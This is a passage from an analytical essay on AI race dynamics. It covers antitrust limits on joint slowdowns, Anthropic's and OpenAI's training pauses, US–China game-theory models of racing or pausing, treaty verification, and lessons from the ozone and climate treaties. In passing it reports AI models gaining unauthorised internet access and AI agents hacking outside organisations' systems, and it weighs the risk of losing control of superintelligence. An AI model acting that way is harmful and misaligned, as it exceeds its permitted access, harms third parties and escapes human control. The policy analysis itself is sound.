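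None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. An outside auditor could help companies keep to such a limit if rivals saw the results, but the auditors in the accord report to the company's own board. The accord may reduce accidents, particularly if companies take seriously its instruction to stop their models from hacking other people's systems. But it does little to assure a careful company that its competitors won't race ahead.

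### When it is illegal to agree to slow down

Antitrust law is an obstacle that has little to do with selfishness. It forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, because companies that agree to produce less or improve more slowly usually harm their customers. An agreement to slow down AI could look much like an ordinary cartel.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation, but object to the companies deciding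 together to restrain themselves.

Sincere safety concerns may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a group can't defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies have more freedom to agree on a common safety test than on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

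This law allows a company in a trust game to slow down alone, which may not benefit it, but discourages companies from giving each other the assurances that would make slowing down worthwhile.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law to begin the work. The companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration meant that the companies were trying to keep out competitors, a charge similar to regulatory capture. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse".

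Suspicion of a joint slowdown is reasonable, since it would let all the AI companies spend less on their next models. But the government could supervise the companies under an antitrust exemption. American law already lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors in an emergency, with officials overseeing the meetings, and the government did this for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also set the limit itself, so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on one.

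### How much the voluntary delays achieve

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, went further and proposed a law that would make companies assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies use each new model to build the next one, and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei also described several steps that Anthropic had already taken by itself, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

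Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). It also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into stronger ones. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

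The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, tried to estimate the effect. It found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The reason is that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can presumably start the delayed training with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods achieve more if a developer applies them to one model after another, because the delays add up:

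| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposed law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic also wanted more than a delay. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, six weeks might be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

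Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that even an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks this will require many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If Lifland is right, Anthropic's measures are far too small. Even on Amodei's view they are only a start, because they amount to weeks out of the year or two he wants.

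OpenAI's pauses were shorter and followed problems with its own systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training. It stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

### What restraint says about motives

Amodei has offered some restraint alone and some on condition that others join in. He has also refused to stop AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". It is tempting to read the first as altruism, the second as calculation and the third as greed, but each has more than one explanation:

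| What a company does | Why a selfish company might do it | Why a company that cares about others might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down alone | To attract staff and customers, or because it expects rivals to follow | To reduce the danger, even at a loss |
| Offers to slow down if others do | Joint pacing would pay, or it expects the others to say no | Slowing alone would give the lead to someone less careful |
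| Refuses to slow down | Racing pays better | It thinks rivals are more dangerous, or that delay costs lives |

A company gives the best evidence of good motives when it slows down without its rivals, but only if doing so costs it something. If investors want 10% a year, postponing all of a $1 trillion company's profits by six weeks would cut its value by about $11 billion. Anthropic's delay must have cost much less, because the company kept selling its existing models and continued its research. The timing counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because it announced the delay less than two weeks after listing on the stock market, when new shareholders might not have welcomed the news.

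Amodei describes how restraint can benefit a company. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. The strategy is an appealing way to improve an industry full of self-interested companies, but makes it harder to tell whether the company that goes first is being generous.

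The strategy also works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks this makes the strategy a bad deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which he says are still badly inadequate. He finds that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it may have had no choice.

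A pause after an accident is weaker evidence, since even a selfish company would stop to fix a system that is attacking other people's computers. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but this was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

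A company's conditional offer to cooperate is least informative before anyone has met the condition, because a company that intends to cheat can easily make the same offer and has good reason to. The offer becomes more informative when the company makes sacrifices to help make the condition achievable. For example, it could admit evaluators before its rivals do, which would make cheating harder to hide, or support a law that would bind the company itself, provided it keeps supporting the law once Congress might actually pass it.

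Refusing to slow down doesn't prove selfishness either. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a company that expects its rivals to race will refuse to slow down alone, even if it has the same motives as a company that is pacing with a rival it trusts. Refusal is stronger evidence of selfishness if the company also turns down a deal that would bind everyone and that outsiders could verify, because it then can't blame its competitors. Even so, it might sincerely believe that the danger is small or that delay would cause deaths.

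Even American companies that trusted one another completely might not agree to slow down for long. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A longer pause could give the lead to companies outside the agreement, and no contract between American firms can prevent that.

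## Distrust between states

Slowing down both Chinese and American AI companies requires an agreement between governments, and nobody can force governments to keep it. Without that enforcement, states can end up in a harmful competition even if each only wants to be safe.

Distrust can drive two states to arm against each other even when neither wants anything the other has. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that fears attack enlarges its army. Its neighbour can't be sure the army is only for defence, so it enlarges its own, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. In a security dilemma like this, the steps each state takes to protect itself threaten the other, and both end up poorer and no safer.

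Jervis thought the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If attacking is easier, a state that waits to see what its neighbour does may wait too long. Tanks are an example of the second condition because, unlike a border fortress, they can be used to attack as well as defend.

AI clearly meets the second condition, because a model that can find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in another country's. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that a very advanced system could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a perfect missile defence, so that the enemy could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. Even so, a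 government that fears losing its deterrent may be quicker to attack in a crisis.

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected in 1996 that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have a reason to arm. On this view, states distrust each other because some states really are aggressors. Two states that aren't greedy can still distrust each other because other states are greedy, just as honest people lock their doors because of burglars.

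### Why states miss deals that would help both

War is expensive, so there is nearly always some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states don't find it. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth $100 billion, a war would cost each $10 billion, and A would win 60% of the time. Fighting is worth $50 billion to A and $30 billion to B. Any split that gives A between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both than fighting.

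One obstacle is private information. Suppose A thinks it would win 80% of the time, while B thinks A would win only 40% of the time. A will accept no less than $70 billion and B will concede no more than $50 billion, so no settlement satisfies both. Sharing what they know could narrow the gap, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says. A state that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength may also help its enemy prepare for it.

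The other obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose both agree that the odds are even today, but that A will be strong enough next year to win 80% of the time. If B fights now, it can expect $40 billion. If B waits, A can demand at least $70 billion next year, which leaves B with $30 billion at most. A may sincerely promise to split the territory equally forever, but nothing will hold A to that promise once it is stronger, so B does better by attacking now.

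These states are self-interested, and if each cared about the other's people as much as its own, they would have little to fight about. But they would also reach a deal with a much smaller change, such as a reliable count of each side's forces or a guarantee that A will keep its word.

Both obstacles are larger for AI than for most weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two rivals could both expect to win. Power could also shift faster than ever before, and the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to ignore all its earlier promises. Advanced AI might eventually help states monitor treaties and make binding commitments, but perhaps only after the most dangerous part of the race.

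### When a selfish state would pause

Even a state that cares only about itself might want to stop developing superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, because losing control of superintelligence would hurt the state that built it as much as anyone else. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

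A simplified example, with payoffs chosen only for illustration, shows the idea. Two equal states can each race or pause. Winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0, a shared pause is worth 0.5 to each, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise a state that races alone wins, and two racing states are equally likely to win. One state's average payoffs are:

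| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, racing is always better by 0.425. If the rival pauses, pausing is better when

0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15*C*,

which is true when *C* is above about 2.3. Below that, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, they are in a trust game. Both states are equally selfish in the two games, and all that has changed is how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

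A catastrophe is no worse than losing when *C* is 0, and when *C* is 2.3, the gap between losing and catastrophe is 2.3 times the gap between winning and losing. Most people would probably give human extinction a *C* well above 2.3, since the citizens of a losing country would at least be alive. But a ruler who would rather see everyone dead than live under a foreign power has a *C* near 0.

The cutoff is sensitive to the other assumptions:

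| Assumption | *C* above which it is a trust game |
|---|---|
| 15% risk, as above | 2.3 |
| 30% risk | 0.7 |
| 5% risk | 9 |
| 1% risk | 49 |
| 15% risk, but racing also brings other benefits worth 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 15% risk, but a state expects only 0.3 from a shared pause | 3.7 |

The risk of catastrophe matters most in a leader's decision to race. A leader who thinks the risk is 1% will race, even if the rival is certain to pause, unless a catastrophe seems about 50 times as bad as winning seems good. If the two states disagree about the danger, the more worried one gains little from being right, because it knows its rival will race and therefore races too.

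Even above the cutoff, the states need to trust each other. With *C* at 5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 52% likely to pause too. That threshold rises to 68% if losing is also as bad as winning is good, say because the winner would rule over the loser, while a shared pause is still worth 0.5.

More concern for foreigners helps up to a point. With *C* at 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which becomes a trust game if each state gives the other's gains and losses more than about 0.31 of the weight it gives its own. But as in the first trust game, a state that is sure its rival will race will also race, at any weight below 1.

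### Four situations

The full model has four variables. The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. *C* is the cost of losing control, as before. Roussel and colleagues describe the last variable, *σ*, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas, so *σ* works more like luck in the race.

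A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses accepts none. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* is 0.15/*σ*. When *σ* is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 4.5, which raises an even chance of winning to 82%. The pausing state can still win, without risking catastrophe. Pausing unilaterally therefore reduces the danger somewhat, which it never does in the simplified example.

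Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* > *W* × *q* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1.

If the rival races, it should still pause when

*C* > 0.85 × *W* × *q* × (e^*B* − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

These conditions lead to four situations. In *harmony*, both states pause because racing is too dangerous to be worth it. In *preemption*, both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In *trust*, each does best by doing what the other does. In *subversion*, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

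With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

States are in a trust game only when they are fairly evenly matched. If one is far ahead, better diplomacy won't help much, because the leading state is willing to pause anyway and only the state behind needs persuading.

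A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With equal rivals and *W* at 0.7, the trust game begins at 0.8 and harmony at 5.9. So it matters whether Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, because a country that came second would have less to fear if it could still defend itself. More luck also makes pausing easier, because racing then gives less of an advantage. With *W* back at 1 and *σ* at 0.2, harmony begins at 2.2.

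The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that someone then builds superintelligence safely. A real moratorium might only postpone the danger if safety researchers made no progress. The model also treats each state as a single person who chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits, and note that an American president has to think about elections as well as the national interest.

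Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office in 2025 and cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the European Union and Britain are also moving away from safety rules and towards competitiveness. The trend is therefore less steady than Roussel and colleagues suggest, although governments may have changed their minds again since AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026.

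### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as humans. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the best reason to race, the prospect of overwhelming military power, is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner that power, the other side has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, as B did in Fearon's example. Racing also makes it more likely that humans lose control of the system, and a government that kept control might no longer need to answer to voters. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a trust game, in which both would be better off if both held back.

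The simplified example shows roughly how much their first point could matter. If racing adds a 10% chance of a ruinous war to the 15% chance of losing control, the trust game begins when *C* is 1.0 instead of 2.3.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing to superintelligence. He thinks that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could dominate the world, and that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work. He also doubts that a treaty would hold, because a country could break out too easily and gain too much by doing so. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warns that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and points to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

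Pethokoukis warns against a pause by the United States alone. That would usually be a mistake in a trust game too, so we can't tell from his warning which game the two countries are in. Katzke and Futerman's opponents need the stronger claim that the United States should race even if it were sure that China would stop. Some may believe this because they think the risk is small, or because they expect large benefits from AI long before superintelligence. A 2026 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation includes such early benefits, along with each state's beliefs about the costs and how soon the technology will arrive. Roussel and colleagues describe the model as bringing the two views together.

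Aschenbrenner's point about breaking out is harder to answer, because it applies even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs. Two states that would both prefer to pause will race if each thinks the other could cheat in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds that China doesn't yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first. If that is right, American leaders could start a race by assuming that China is already racing.

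### What outsiders can check

Training the largest models takes buildings full of specialised chips. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can also estimate how many a country has bought, although smuggling makes these estimates less reliable.

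It is much harder to know what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one answering customers' questions. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from each chip, so the same limit on computing power allows more capable models over time. Satellites can't detect a better training method, a copy of a stolen model or a skipped safety test.

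Inspectors would therefore need to go inside or install monitoring equipment there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), reviews the options, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers think a combination could eventually work, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

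Secrecy is a political obstacle as well as a technical one. Chatham House says that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. American officials would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control generally faces this problem, because inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to help an enemy.

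Inspections needn't be perfect to be useful, but they must catch a cheat before it has superintelligence. In the simplified example with *C* at 1, a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 0.70 and a shared pause 0.5. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other state to catch up, the cheat gets only the 0.275 that comes from both racing. If they catch more than 47% of cheats this early, cheating is worth less than a shared pause, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. Above a detection rate of about 82%, cheating is worth less than a shared pause even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

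In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that each superpower could deter the other from trying to gain dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. This requires less trust than a treaty, but a government would still have to know what its rival was building. If it sabotaged the wrong data centre, it could start the war it was trying to avoid.

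### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, and agreed at the May summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. That would reduce the information problem for the United States, but China has a reason to disclose less if the talks look like intelligence gathering.

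In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) closely matches the American one. The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

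The incident channel addresses the security dilemma. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company on their own, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither side has made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what they would tell each other. A government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident, so the channel can't replace evidence. The channel is also useless if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

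Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The clearest result on AI was a narrower agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how this would work. A similar 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

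These agreements reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but none of them limits how fast either country develops AI. They also show little about either country's intentions, because setting up a hotline, for example, means giving up almost nothing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states build trust through gestures that require more sacrifice than an aggressor would accept. In 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops, which made it harder to believe that he was planning to invade Western Europe.

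Still, small agreements may make larger ones possible. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who thinks the United States and China may start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December, and governments that deal with each other this often have more to lose by cheating.

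### Does Trump distrust China, or want to win?

Trump has mostly objected to AI regulation itself, whereas a government held back only by distrust of its rival would ask for inspections. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" apart from some "bad elements" that needed careful management, and said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

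This fits national self-interest combined with a low estimate of the danger. In the simplified example, a leader who thought the risk was 1% would race unless *C* was above 49, even if he trusted Xi completely. Neither better verification nor a little more concern for people in China would change his mind. Evidence that the danger was greater might change it, even if he remained just as selfish. Distrust may still play a part, because a president who doubts that China would keep a promise has little reason to study what he could gain from one. Trump also faces pressure from AI companies that want light regulation.

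At the same summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to cooperate on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The call may be sincere, but Xi also urged governments to use more AI in industry, and a country that is behind loses little by asking the leader to be careful. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is behind also has more to gain by racing while the other pauses. Xi's call would be more credible if China offered to let foreigners inspect its largest data centres.

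The export controls look more like a security dilemma. Washington restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new restrictions among the threats to the improved relationship. American officials present the controls as protection against a military rival. To Beijing they can look like an attempt to hold China back permanently, which gives it a reason to build a chip industry the United States can't control. China can also apply pressure of its own, as it did in 2025 when it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need.

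Corporate greed is a poor explanation for the American controls, since they stop Nvidia from selling some of its most profitable products in a huge market. They do help American AI developers, so commercial interests may explain part of their support. The controls widen the gap between the two countries, which makes the United States more willing to pause but China less willing. In the earlier table, China would match an American pause at a *C* of 1.6 if the countries were level, but only at 3.7 if the United States had a 90% chance of winning.

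### What the UN can do

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states. If governments disagree mainly because they estimate the danger differently, a panel trusted by both superpowers could help more than its lack of power suggests. In the simplified example, if two states raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%, the *C* above which they would prefer a joint pause would fall from 9 to 2.3.

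But neither body can inspect a data centre or punish a government. Chatham House adds that the UN usually works by consensus, so its agreements tend to shrink to what the least willing members will accept. The United States is among the least willing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China has been more welcoming, and in the same year proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. It suggested putting the headquarters in Shanghai, which would also give China more influence.

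The United States could gain from a treaty that limited both it and China, even if it acted only in its own interest, because American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of an AI system. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to. This argument overlooks the danger from AI developed elsewhere.

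Chatham House is more persuasive when it predicts that serious cooperation will come, if at all, after a crisis that makes doing nothing clearly worse than working together. A crisis would raise governments' estimates of the danger, which, judging by the model, could be enough to make selfish states want a pause. They would still need a way to check on each other, and building one could take years, so the work would have to begin before the crisis.

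## Why some treaties work when every state pursues its own interest

Inspectors can detect treaty violations, but nobody can force a government to sign a treaty. A treaty between selfish states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to comply without a higher authority compelling it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries such a treaty can sustain as members.

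Suppose each of 100 identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone spends 3.5 to gain 1, so without a treaty no country acts. If all 100 act, each gets a net benefit of 100 − 3.5, or 96.5.

Barrett assumes that the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would lose 0.5 each by acting, so they do nothing. Four gain 0.5 each, so they act:

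| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | (no outsiders) |

If one of the four countries leaves, the other three stop acting and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to 0, so all four stay. But a fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining.

The 100 countries might try to protect a larger treaty by agreeing that if anyone leaves, everyone stops. The threat would keep selfish countries in if they believed it, but they wouldn't, because the other 99 would still be getting 95.5 each after one country left and would have to give all of it up to punish the leaver. They would do better to renegotiate and carry on. Barrett also shows that it doesn't help if governments always keep their promises, because they can still decline to make any.

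In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit to one country. The table shows three cases with a benefit of 1. The last column gives the altruism weight above which countries would act without a treaty.

| Cost of acting | Stable number of members | Gain to each country if all act | Share of the total gain achieved | Altruism weight |
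|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 4% | 0.025 |
| 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.995 |

Barrett concludes that selfish states can all cooperate only when they have little to gain from it. Concern for others, by contrast, achieves more when there is more to gain. When the possible gains are greatest, a country would act by itself if it valued other countries' gains just over 2.5% as much as its own. This supports the selfishness thesis, because a little concern would achieve what no treaty in the model can.

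However, countries in the model can punish each other only by polluting. Real treaties can also restrict trade and pay reluctant countries to join, and the most successful environmental treaty did both.

### How the ozone treaty succeeded

Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which at first required members only to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs. Every UN member later ratified it, and the world finished phasing out CFCs in 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

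*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because its benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. Officials valued those lives at about $1.3 trillion. Industry expected the freeze to cost about $1 billion by 2000. The United States would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country had, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

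President Reagan disliked regulation, and some of his officials wanted only a freeze. The economic analysis helped settle the argument, and Reagan overruled members of his cabinet, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2024).

The treaty also cost industry less than it had feared. American companies had been looking for substitutes since the 1970s, when consumers turned against spray cans and the government banned most uses of CFCs in them. DuPont, the world's largest producer, had dismissed the danger as "purely speculative", but in 1986, after progress on substitutes, it endorsed international limits. CFCs weren't very profitable, and Sunstein thinks DuPont also wanted to protect its reputation and saw that it could sell substitutes more successfully than its foreign competitors.

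Britain, a large exporter of CFCs with no such head start, opposed strict limits for years. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. Neither the British nor the American government was obviously more generous, and each took a position that suited its own companies.

Other countries still had to join, because factories could have moved to any that stayed out. Members therefore had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped buying many products that contained them. A similar rule changes the example with 100 countries. Suppose trade with each other country is worth 0.1, and members trade only with members. Trade aside, joining still leaves a country 2.5 worse off, after counting its own benefit from acting. If 20 others have joined, it would gain 20 trading partners and lose 79 by joining, so it stays out. If 80 have joined, it would gain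 80 and lose 19. The net gain of 61 partners is worth 6.1, which is more than 2.5, so it joins. Once more than 62 others have joined, every remaining country is better off joining too.

Members are also more likely to carry out this threat, because each of the other 99 countries loses only 0.1 by shutting out one country but would lose 95.5 by abandoning the treaty.

But the trade rule creates a trust game, in which the first countries to join lose out if too few others follow. The Montreal Protocol reduced that risk by taking effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

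Poorer countries had less reason to join. They had used few CFCs, and many of their people were only just becoming able to afford a refrigerator. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to a fund that would pay their extra costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. Richer countries could pay for this out of self-interest, because Chinese CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer over Europe and America too.

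The American calculation wasn't entirely selfish, however. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, points out that officials recognised that their analysis involved ethical choices, including how to treat future generations. They gave future lives the same weight as present ones. Sunstein accepts that this suggests some altruism, but notes that these future people were Americans.

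### Why Kyoto and Paris achieved less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries and none for China or India. Influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose by taking part even if every other country complied, and it never ratified the treaty. Sunstein says that officials of both parties believed the treaty was a bad deal, but he doesn't say that the analyses were right. In a response to Sunstein, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw criticises the reliance on cost-benefit analysis and says the comparison plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change. CFCs were a few products of one industry, whereas fossil fuels power most of the economy.

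Kyoto also had no penalty for staying out. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could leave the treaty before then. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and faced no penalty.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Governments must submit their targets and report on their progress, but the agreement doesn't penalise them for falling short. Genovese describes this as a bet that supporters of climate policy would grow stronger within each country. Almost every country joined, as Barrett's model would predict for a treaty that demands so little, though the United States has since left twice.

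The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* (2026) compares the latest pledges with a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. All figures are relative to emissions in 2025:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries keep their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

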